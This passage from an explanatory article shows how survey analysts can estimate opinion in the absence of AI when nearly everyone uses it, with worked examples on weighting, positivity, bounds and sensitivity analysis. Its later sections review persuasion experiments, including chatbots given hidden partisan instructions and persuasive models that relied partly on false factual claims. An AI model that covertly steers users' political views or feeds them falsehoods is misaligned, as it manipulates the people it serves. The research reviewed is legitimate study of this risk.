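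The 95% figure depends on a broad definition of AI use. The list of uses included automatic captions on YouTube and translation tools such as Google Translate, and the latest edition added three options about companionship and therapy. Only 56% of the students had used AI to generate text. An analyst who counted only text generation as exposure would have hundreds of unexposed students, but many of them would have used AI in other ways.

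Some student populations are further from universal use. In the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) at St. Olaf College in the US, 28% of students said they had not used a generative AI tool that school year. The share ranged from 21% to 49% across groups of subjects and was highest in interdisciplinary studies and the humanities.

### How large weights reduce precision

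In the original 10,000-person example, the whole population answered the survey, so there was no sampling error. Suppose instead that the 10,000 people are a random sample from a large country, where half the adults are younger and half are older. The estimate of support without AI now has a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it from the true figure:

SE = √( Σs Ws² × ps(1 − ps) / ns )

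where Ws is the share of the population in stratum s, ps is support among that stratum's non-users, and ns is the number of those non-users in the sample. When 80% of younger and 20% of older adults use AI, the sample has 1,000 younger and 4,000 older non-users. Their support is 60% and 40%, so ps(1 − ps) is 0.24 in both groups. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.24 / 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.24 / 4,000), or 0.87 points.

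The effective sample size expresses the same loss of precision as a number of people. It is the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise as the weighted ones:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each non-user's weight. Here it is 10,000² / (1,000 × 5² + 4,000 × 1.25²) = 3,200, so the unequal weights make 5,000 answers worth only 3,200. The formula comes from an approximation by the survey statistician Leslie Kish and works best when answers vary about equally in every stratum.

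The table shows what happens as adoption rises.

| Younger and older adults who use AI | Non-users in the sample | People each younger non-user represents | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 5,000 | 5 | 3,200 | 0.87 points |
| 90% and 40% | 3,500 | 10 | 1,714 | 1.2 points |
| 95% and 50% | 2,750 | 20 | 909 | 1.6 points |
| 98% and 60% | 2,100 | 50 | 381 | 2.5 points |
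| 99.8% and 60% | 2,010 | 500 | 40 | 7.8 points |

If 98% of younger people and 60% of older people use AI, the sample still has 2,100 non-users, but the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from a simple random sample of 381. The 100 younger non-users account for half the estimate, so a different answer from one of them would move the national figure by half a point. Bringing the standard error back to 0.87 points would require a total sample of about 84,000.

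A researcher could instead look specifically for younger non-users. Increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.95 points. But if only 2% of younger adults are non-users, finding 1,000 of them means contacting about 50,000 people.

Real data can be even more lopsided. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, compared medical spending by white and Asian Americans, and weighted each group to match the two combined. One Asian woman with an exceptionally high body mass index carried about a third of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents. The weighting left the two groups less alike than they were before.

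*Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* examines the effective sample size as a warning sign that some strata have too few people. The effective sample size can't detect a stratum with no non-users. Suppose every younger adult uses AI, while use among older adults is still 20%. The 4,000 remaining non-users are all older and have equal weights, so the effective sample size rises from 3,200 to 4,000. Their weighted average is 40%, which is correct for older adults but 10 points too low for the country. Adding up the weights reveals the problem, because they total 5,000 in a sample of 10,000 people.

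### How regression hides an empty stratum

Regression can produce an estimate for younger adults even when none of them are non-users. Suppose the survey finds 70% support among younger adults, all of whom use AI. Among older adults, support is 50% for users and 40% for non-users. The analyst fits an additive model, which assumes that AI changes support by the same number of points at every age:

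support = a + b × younger + c × user

Support among older non-users is 40%, so a = 40. Support among older users is 10 points higher, so c = 10. Support among younger users is 70%, so b = 70 − 40 − 10 = 20. To predict younger adults' support without AI, the analyst leaves out c and gets 40 + 20 = 60%.

The model fits all three observed figures exactly, but the data are also consistent with a country where AI has raised younger adults' support by 20 points.

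| Group | Support in the survey | Support without AI if the effect is 10 points at every age | Support without AI if the effect is 20 points for younger adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Older users | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Older non-users | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 56% | 50% | 45% |

In the first country AI has raised support by 6 points, and in the second by 11. The survey can't distinguish the two countries, because the difference depends on how younger non-users would answer, and there are none. The estimate also depends on the model. For example, if AI multiplies support by the same factor at every age, the factor is 50 / 40 = 1.25, and younger adults' support without AI would be 70% / 1.25 = 56%.

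The regression's margin of error accounts for chance differences between samples, but not for the possibility that the additive model is wrong. With 5,000 younger users, 1,000 older users and 4,000 older non-users, the standard error of the 60% estimate is 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 56% to 64%, which excludes the second country's true value of 50%.

The gap is harder to notice when the analyst enters age in years and fits the model only to non-users. Suppose non-users' support is 44% among people in their fifties, 40% in their sixties and 36% in their seventies, and there are no younger non-users. A straight line through these figures rises 4 points for each decade younger and predicts 56% for people in their twenties. The software prints this prediction in the same way as the one for people in their sixties, though the model was fitted without data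 from anyone under 50.

Predicting an answer for a 65-year-old here is interpolation, because there are non-users both younger and older than that, while predicting one for a 25-year-old is extrapolation. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a check that King and Zeng proposed in 2006 for telling these apart with several variables. With two variables, such as age and income, the analyst plots the non-users as points and draws the outline that a rubber band stretched around them would make. Estimates for users outside the outline are extrapolations. With many variables, a large share of users will usually fall outside it.

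### When the last non-users are unusual

The 2.5-point standard error accounts for the small number of younger non-users (100), but not for the possibility that they don't represent other younger adults. People who still avoid AI when 98% of their age group uses it may have strong reasons for doing so. Ignorability can therefore become less plausible as positivity comes closer to failing.

Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 younger adults in the sample refuse to use AI on principle, and only 20% of those 100 support the policy. The other 4,900 take up AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their views. Without AI, about 61% of them would support the policy, so support among all younger adults would be 60%. Support among older non-users stays at 40%, and the true figure for the country without AI is 50%.

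| Younger adults who use AI | Younger non-users | Share who refuse on principle | Support among younger non-users | Estimate for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 10% | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| 90% | 500 | 20% | 52.7% | 46.3% |
| 95% | 250 | 40% | 44.5% | 42.2% |
| 98% | 100 | 100% | 20% | 30% |

The opinions people would hold without AI don't change, but the estimate falls from 48.4% to 30% because refusers make up a growing share of the remaining non-users. The error grows from 1.6 points at 80% adoption, which many analysts would accept, to 20 points at 98%, where the margin of error from sampling is only about 4 points. An analyst who repeated the survey each year would attribute the growing gap to AI.

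An analyst who knew which people refused AI on principle could restore ignorability by adjusting for refusal. At 80% adoption this works well. The 100 refusers represent only themselves, the other 900 younger non-users represent the remaining 4,900 people, and the estimate is 50%. At 98% adoption the same adjustment is impossible because everyone who doesn't refuse on principle uses AI, so the stratum of 4,900 people contains no non-users.

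*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this conflict is general. Analysts add variables to make ignorability more believable, but those variables also let them predict more accurately who uses AI. If a model could tell users from non-users with 98% accuracy, at least 80% of people would be in strata where more than 90% or fewer than 10% use AI.

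D'Amour and colleagues also study strict overlap, which requires everyone's probability of using AI to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. To estimate the no-AI distribution, the analyst needs only a minimum probability of being a non-user. Suppose that half the population uses AI, everyone has at least a 10% chance of being a non-user, and the analyst adjusts for 100 variables that are unrelated to one another within each group. A version of their bound for this case implies that users and non-users can differ by an average of at most 0.28 standard deviations per variable. With 1,000 variables, the limit is 0.09. Real variables such as age, education and income are related, which loosens the limit, but an analyst with thousands of variables should not assume that the condition holds.

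Some evidence suggests that non-users are already unusual in places where AI use is common. In the UK student poll, 12% of students without paid work said they had no interest in using AI tools for their studies, compared with 6% of all students. In the advertising experiments that Gordon and colleagues analysed, errors were also larger where fewer people were unexposed. Both a shortage of comparable people and differences in who the unexposed people were could have contributed to this.

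The last non-users need not have unusual opinions. If they don't use AI because their employer blocks it or their internet connection is poor, their opinions may resemble those of users once the analyst has adjusted for occupation and region. Asking non-users why they don't use AI would help to show whether such practical reasons are more common than reasons tied to their opinions, and only a few people would need to answer.

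### What each response gives up

*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes the available responses as a trade-off in which the analyst moves from the original question to one that the data can answer. The table applies several responses to the example with 98% and 60% adoption, where the true figure is 50%. Its figures assume that non-users are typical for their age and that AI raises support by 10 points in every user group.

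| Response | Estimate | Standard error | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weighting by age | 50% | 2.5 points | Precision |
| Merge the age groups | 41% | 1.1 points | Comparison of people of the same age |
| Trim the sample | 40% | 1.1 points | Any estimate for younger adults |
| Use overlap weights | 41.5% | 1.1 points | The country's actual age mix |
| Extrapolate from an additive model | 50% | 1.2 points | Protection against a wrong model |
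| Use an older survey | Depends on how opinion has changed | Depends on the survey | Current answers |

Merging strata makes up for the shortage of non-users in some of them by treating different kinds of people as alike. Here it means using the overall rate among non-users, 41%, for everyone. The standard error more than halves, but the estimate is 9 points too low because nearly all the non-users are older. Merging adds no bias when the strata would have the same opinions without AI. For example, people who get a free chatbot from their employer can be merged with people who don't, if the reasons for the difference are unrelated to opinion.

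Trimming means dropping people for whom the sample has too few comparable people. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) looked for the subsample in which researchers can estimate a treatment's effect most precisely. They found that in many cases researchers can come close to it with the simple rule of dropping everyone whose estimated probability of exposure is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

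Their simplest example has only two strata, men and women. The precision of the estimated effect in each depends on e(1 − e), where e is the share exposed. If the strata are the same size and answers vary equally in both, dropping one gives a more precise estimate when its e(1 − e) is less than a third of the other's. In the 10,000-person example, e(1 − e) is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for younger adults and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for older ones, so dropping the younger adults gives a more precise estimate. With older adoption at 60%, dropping them improves precision once younger adoption passes about 91%, which is close to the general rule.

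The gain in precision can be very large. In a well-known dataset on job training, Crump and colleagues' method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people and, by their calculations, cut the variance by a factor of 160,000. Most of the people dropped were so unlike the trainees that the effect of training on them was almost impossible to estimate.

Trimming leaves the analyst with an accurate estimate of no-AI support among older adults, 40%, but no estimate for anyone else. A yearly series would also be misleading, because estimated support without AI would drop suddenly from 50% to 40% when younger adults' use passed 90% and they left the sample. The rule's lower limit is unnecessary for estimating the no-AI distribution, since nearly everyone in strata with few or no users has already given their no-AI opinion.

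Results can depend heavily on the cut-off for excluding people with extreme probabilities. Li and colleagues estimated the gap in yearly medical spending between white and Hispanic adults at $699 with everyone included. The estimate was $611 when they kept only people with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, $1,326 for 0.05 to 0.95, and $1,171 for 0.1 to 0.9.

Li and colleagues recommend overlap weights, which reduce people's influence gradually instead of using a cut-off. Each non-user's weight is the probability that someone like them uses AI, and each user's weight is the probability that someone like them doesn't. No weight can exceed 1, so no one person can dominate the result. In the example, the 100 younger non-users get a weight of 0.98 each and the 2,000 older ones get 0.6 each, for totals of 98 and 1,200. The resulting 41.5% applies to a population in which more than nine in ten people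 are older.

That population consists mainly of people who might or might not use AI. Li and colleagues argue that such people are often the most interesting to study, like the kind of patient doctors disagree about treating. A researcher asking whether AI changes opinions at all could reasonably study them, and in this example overlap weights give the correct effect on users, 10 points. But if the effect were 20 points for younger users and 10 for older ones, overlap weights would give 10.8 points, while the average across all users would be 16.2. A developer who wants the whole country's no-AI distribution can't use an estimate for a different population. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a tutorial on these weights, advise researchers to choose one main target population and treat estimates for others as supplementary.

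Extrapolation keeps the whole population but relies on a model where data are missing. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the effect is the same for everyone, researchers can estimate it where users and non-users overlap and apply it elsewhere. The analyst can partly test this assumption while some younger non-users remain. Suppose the effect on younger adults is 20 points, so their support without AI would be 50%. The additive model predicts 59%, but support among the 100 younger non-users is about 50%. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the analyst couldn't confidently reject the model. The model would put national support without AI at 49%, when the true figure is 45%.

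Petersen and colleagues also suggest changing the intervention. A researcher could ask what people would think if nobody used a chatbot daily, instead of what they would think without AI. In the Pew survey, 31% of adults under 30 were daily users, which leaves many people of the same age for comparison. The answer would still include the influence of occasional use.

Older surveys contain more non-users. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 33% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT in 2023, and 61% said they used it in 2026. Surveys from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain no ChatGPT users. But opinions also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so the analyst has to adjust the old answers for those changes. Suppose younger adults' support was 57% in 2022, and support among older people who still don't use AI has risen from 37%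 to 40% since then. Adding the same 3 points to the younger adults' figure gives 60%.

This assumes that younger adults' opinions would have shifted as much as those of older non-users, which becomes less plausible as the survey ages. The old survey also covers a smaller share of younger adults each year, and by the early 2030s hardly anyone under 30 will have been old enough to take it.

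## How far the answer can move if the assumptions fail

Analysts can rarely prove that users and non-users are comparable, but instead of a single estimate they can report the range of answers that remain possible if an assumption fails completely or by a limited amount. In the original 10,000-person example, the survey shows 55% support for the policy and adjustment gives 50%. The width of the range around these figures depends on what the analyst is willing to assume.

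### The worst case

Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski worked out what data can show when the analyst assumes nothing about why people chose a treatment. In the example, 2,200 of the 10,000 people are non-users who support the policy, and their answers are their no-AI opinions. The no-AI opinions of the 5,000 users are unknown. If all the users would oppose the policy without AI, support would be 22%. If all of them would support it, support would be (2,200 + 5,000) / 10,000, or 72%.

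In symbols:

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(Y = 1, A = 0) + P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) × P(A = 1)

The survey gives every term except P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1), the share of users who would support the policy if they had not used AI. That share can be anything from 0 to 1, and the formula multiplies it by the share of people who use AI. The range is therefore always as wide as the share of people who use AI, which here is 50 points.

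Neither interviewing more people nor adjusting for age narrows the range. Without AI, support could be between 12% and 92% among younger adults and between 32% and 52% among older ones. Averaging the two groups gives 22% to 72% again.

The range always includes the survey's own figure, because AI may have changed nobody's answer. Worst-case bounds can therefore never show that AI has had an influence. Here, AI could have raised support by as much as 33 points or lowered it by as much as 17. The bounds are more useful when exposure is rare. If only 8% of people are exposed, the range is 8 points wide, provided the other 92% really are unexposed.

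The bounds are also wider when a stratum has no non-users. Suppose every younger adult uses AI, but the analyst still trusts the adjusted figure of 40% for older adults. Younger adults' support without AI could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the range for the country is 20% to 70%. If the analyst doesn't trust the adjustment for older adults either, the range is 16% to 76%.

Assumptions about direction can narrow the bounds a lot. If AI has not lowered users' support overall, support without AI can't be above the survey's 55%. If users without AI would have been at least as supportive as non-users of the same age, support without AI can't be below 50%. An analyst who accepts both assumptions can report 50% to 55%. But the second assumption fails if opponents were more likely to take up AI, and the true figure could then be below 50%.

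### Allowing users and non-users to differ

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer changes if users and non-users differ by a limited amount, since few analysts would believe that every user might have opposed the policy. One way to set the limit is with odds, the share who support a policy divided by the share who oppose it. Among younger non-users, 60% support the policy and 40% oppose it, so the odds are 1.5. Among older non-users they are 40/60, or about 0.67.

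If, in each age group, the users' odds of support without AI could be anywhere from half to twice the non-users' odds, then younger users' odds would be between 0.75 and 3, which means support of 42.9% to 75%. Older users' support would be between 25% and 57.1%. Adding supporters among non-users, younger users and older users, in that order, gives a highest possible total of 2,200 + 3,000 + 571, or 57.7%, and a lowest of 2,200 + 1,714 + 250, or 41.6%.

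| Largest factor between users' and non-users' odds | Support without AI |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 50% |
| 1.25 | 47.3% to 52.6% |
| 1.54 | 44.8% to 55% |
| 2 | 41.6% to 57.7% |
| 3 | 37.2% to 61.4% |
| No limit | 22% to 72% |

A factor of about 1.54 is enough to reach 55% and erase AI's estimated influence. This is close to the difference in the survey, where users' odds of support are 1.56 times non-users' among younger adults and 1.5 times among older ones. An analyst who assumes a factor this large is attributing the whole difference to the kind of people who use AI.

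The same factor also describes who uses AI. If it is 2, people who would support the policy without AI have twice the odds of using AI as people of the same age who would oppose it. Readers can therefore compare the factor with known differences.

| Source of the difference between users and non-users | Factor |
|---|---|
| Party, if every Democrat supported the policy and every Republican opposed it, at the rates of frequent AI use at work that Bloom and Makridis found | 1.3 |
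| Living in a city, in country A | 1.2 (younger), 1.5 (older) |
| Age, in the original example | 1.6 |
| Earlier opinion, in the example with no AI effect | 4.8 |

The figure for age is calculated as if the survey hadn't recorded age. Support among non-users is 44%, and the age-adjusted estimate of what support among users would be without AI is 56%, so the odds differ by a factor of 1.6. An unrecorded variable that separated users from non-users as strongly as age does could therefore erase the estimated influence.

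Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed this kind of benchmarking for regression in 2020. Their method measures the strength of an omitted variable by how much of the unexplained variation in exposure and in the outcome it would explain. In the example, a variable that explained about 8% of both would be enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The analyst then asks whether an omitted variable could plausibly be as strong as age, education or another variable in the survey.

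Benchmarks can mislead when the missing variable is unlike the recorded ones. In Eckles and Bakshy's study of link sharing, adjusting for age and gender raised the estimated rate of sharing without exposure by a factor of about 1.3. An analyst who assumed that adjusting for any missing variables would raise it by no more than that factor again would have put the rate at 7.3 per 100,000 at most, but the experiment found 19.2. The missing variable was people's earlier sharing, and an opinion survey that doesn't record people's earlier opinions has the same weakness.

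### Outcomes that AI cannot have changed

A negative-control outcome is one that exposure can't have affected, but that the suspected differences between users and non-users would affect. If the two groups still differ on it after adjustment, the adjustment has missed something. Epidemiologists used such an outcome to test studies in which older people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die in winter. The vaccinated were also less likely to die in autumn, before flu was spreading, so at least part of the winter difference came from their being healthier to begin with.

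Party registration in 2020 could play this role for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist then and many US states keep public records of registration. Suppose users are 5 points more likely than non-users of the same age to have registered with the party that favours the policy. Chatbots can't have caused that gap. If users would also have been 5 points more supportive of the policy without AI, the no-AI figure would be 52.5% instead of 50%, and AI's effect would be half as large as the analyst thought.

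The gap in registration may differ from the gap in opinion on the policy, so this correction is only a rough guide. It is usually better to adjust for the 2020 record and use another old record as the check. Finding no gap is also weak evidence unless the control is related to the difference that matters. For example, party registration may be unrelated to enthusiasm for technology, which could affect both AI use and support for data centres.

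### Limiting the effect of AI

The analyst can also start from users' present answers and assume a limit on how far AI could have moved them. If AI moved users' support by at most d points in either direction, and a share p of the population uses AI, support without AI is within p × d points of the survey result. For example, if the survey finds 55% support, half the population uses AI, and the limit is 10 points, support without AI is between 50% and 60%. If the analyst also assumes that AI raised support, the range narrows to 50% to 55%.

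This calculation doesn't use a comparison with non-users, so it still works when everybody uses AI. In that case the survey in the example would show 60%, and the same limit would give a range of 50% to 70%. Like the other ranges, this one leaves out AI's effect on non-users.

Experiments are the obvious source for the limit, but they measure the effect of particular conversations on people who agreed to take part. The limit must cover years of use that people chose for themselves, and it must apply to the net change in support, not the number of people who changed their minds.

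### Experiments with ordinary AI answers

Most people who use AI aren't talking to a system instructed to persuade them, so the most relevant experiments use default answers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 US participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

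The average was 3.57 after the default AI summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's, a difference equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use a liberal or conservative framing, the average was 3.67 with the liberal framing and 3.36 with the conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia's summaries, the default ones moved readers about half as far as the liberal ones did.

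The evidence for the default effect is fairly weak. The effect was statistically clear across all participants but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect within each group. The researchers measured opinions straight after the reading and picked events that few people know about. Karell thinks they would probably have found no effect with events such as the September 11 attacks, on which people already have firm views (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*).

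The comparison with Wikipedia is useful because many people would otherwise have looked there. But it doesn't measure the effect of reading an AI summary instead of reading nothing, which could be larger or smaller.

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues tested conversation instead of reading, with 4,088 participants and models that had no instructions to persuade. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on US political issues and 1.30 on AI policy. These figures count movement in both directions and include changes some people would have made anyway, so they don't measure the net effect. They do set an upper limit on the group's net change within the study, because a group's average can't move further than its members do on average. On political issues that limit is 9.4 points out of 100, and the net change was probably well below it.

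The six models, each from a different developer, had similar effects on participants' views. If that is also true in ordinary use, which product people use may matter less than how often they discuss politics with it. Views also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, but the difference from the group that talked about travel was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### Chatbots with a built-in position

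In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut the share for public safety by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised the share for education by 5.0. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut the share for education by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

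Participants also gave opinions on obscure topics, such as a 1900 wildlife law. On topics that liberals usually favour, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. Comparing a biased chatbot with a neutral one can therefore miss part of AI's effect. Estimating opinion without AI requires a control group that doesn't discuss the topic with an AI.

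In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied moral principles instead of politics. They programmed one version of GPT-4o to judge actions by moral rules and another to judge them by their consequences. In the first study, 124 participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions. Afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they followed rules and by 0.98 in how far they weighed consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

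The researchers call this decay slight, although more than a third of the difference on rules had disappeared. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

In the second study, 274 Americans also gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The researchers conclude that the rule-based chatbot made people more opposed to new policies, including legal abortion and compulsory vaccination, by strengthening their attachment to moral rules. They found no corresponding effect from the chatbot that focused on consequences.

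This policy result is less secure than the change in moral judgments. It is the chatbot's effect on attachment to rules multiplied by the association between that attachment and policy views. The experiment randomised only the chatbot, so other factors could partly explain the association. Religious people, for instance, may be more attached to rules and, for other reasons, more opposed to abortion. An analyst shouldn't use this result to set a limit on AI's effect on policy opinions.

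### AI told to persuade

The largest effects come from models instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned 76,977 UK adults to conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues, or to a control group. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

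In the part of the study that included a follow-up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which suggests that reading AI text influences people less than talking with a chatbot. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, some of them false. A chatbot that answers factual questions also supplies many factual claims, even without instructions to persuade.

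*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the effect as 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with about a third remaining a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. People's views of famous politicians are probably harder to change than their views on a policy they have rarely thought about.

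Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3 points more likely to choose Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, similar comparisons gave differences of 6 to 10 points. These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of talking to one chatbot, compared with no conversation, would be smaller.

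*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured the share of people holding a view, the same quantity as in the 10,000-person example. In its first study, with 12,988 participants, conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. Arguments against a higher minimum wage raised opposition to it by 13.6 points.

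Both effects are above the 10-point limit, and a limit of 20.3 points would widen the range in the example to 44.9%–65.2%. The effects are so large partly because the researchers counted people with no opinion as not holding the view. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement changes the share as much as someone who reverses their position, but moves only a quarter of the way along a five-point scale. A limit taken from average scores therefore can't be applied directly to shares.

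| Study | Instructions to the AI | Immediate effect | Effect remaining later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Summarise history | 2.5 points out of 100, compared with Wikipedia | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues (US election) | Argue for a candidate | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
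| Chen and colleagues | Persuade | 13.6 and 20.3 percentage points in the share holding a view | Not measured |

### From one conversation to years of use

Any of these figures could understate AI's effect on people who have used it for years. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell suggests that the modest effects of default summaries could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, though no experiment has tested this. Suppose each conversation about a policy moves a user 2.5 points in the same direction, and any shift fades steadily, with 40% left after a month. The total shift would eventually level off at about 4 points for someone who has one such conversation a month and 13 points for someone who has one a week.

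For someone who discusses the policy every day, the same calculation gives 83 points, which is not believable. People presumably respond less to an argument they have heard many times, and few discuss one policy every day. But no experiment shows how quickly an argument's effect weakens with repetition, so nobody can say whether the true figure for a weekly user is closer to 3 points or 13.

There are also good reasons to think the experiments overstate the effect of ordinary use. Researchers pay participants to discuss a topic they might never have raised, and usually measure their opinions minutes later. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with AI. Vargiu and Nai note that voters also hear many competing messages and can ignore any source they like. But the experiments could understate the effect if knowing that the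 AI is trying to persuade them makes people more resistant. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election study knew this, and people might resist a chatbot less if they believed it was neutral.

The largest difference is probably how many users discuss a given policy with AI. If a tenth of users have done so and it moved their support by 20 points, the average effect across all users is 2 points, and the range in the example would be 54% to 56%. A 10-point limit therefore looks generous for a policy that few people ask chatbots about, but the experiments don't justify any particular limit for a subject that many users discuss every week with models that lean the same way.

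### Combining the ranges

If an analyst accepts more than one limit, the answer has to satisfy all of them. In the original example, a factor of at most 2 gives 41.6% to 57.7%, and an effect of at most 10 points gives 50% to 60%. Together they give 50% to 57.7%. In a real sample, each end of the range would also have a margin of error.

Sometimes the ranges from the two limits don't overlap. In the example where AI changed nobody's opinion but supporters were more likely to use it, the survey shows 50% and adjustment for age gives 31.25%. Allowing a factor of 2 gives 25% to 39.4%, while limiting AI's effect to 10 points gives 45% to 55%, so at least one of the limits must be wrong. Here the factor is wrong, because its true value is 4.8, but the analyst couldn't learn this from the survey alone and would have to look for evidence of what people thought before they used AI.
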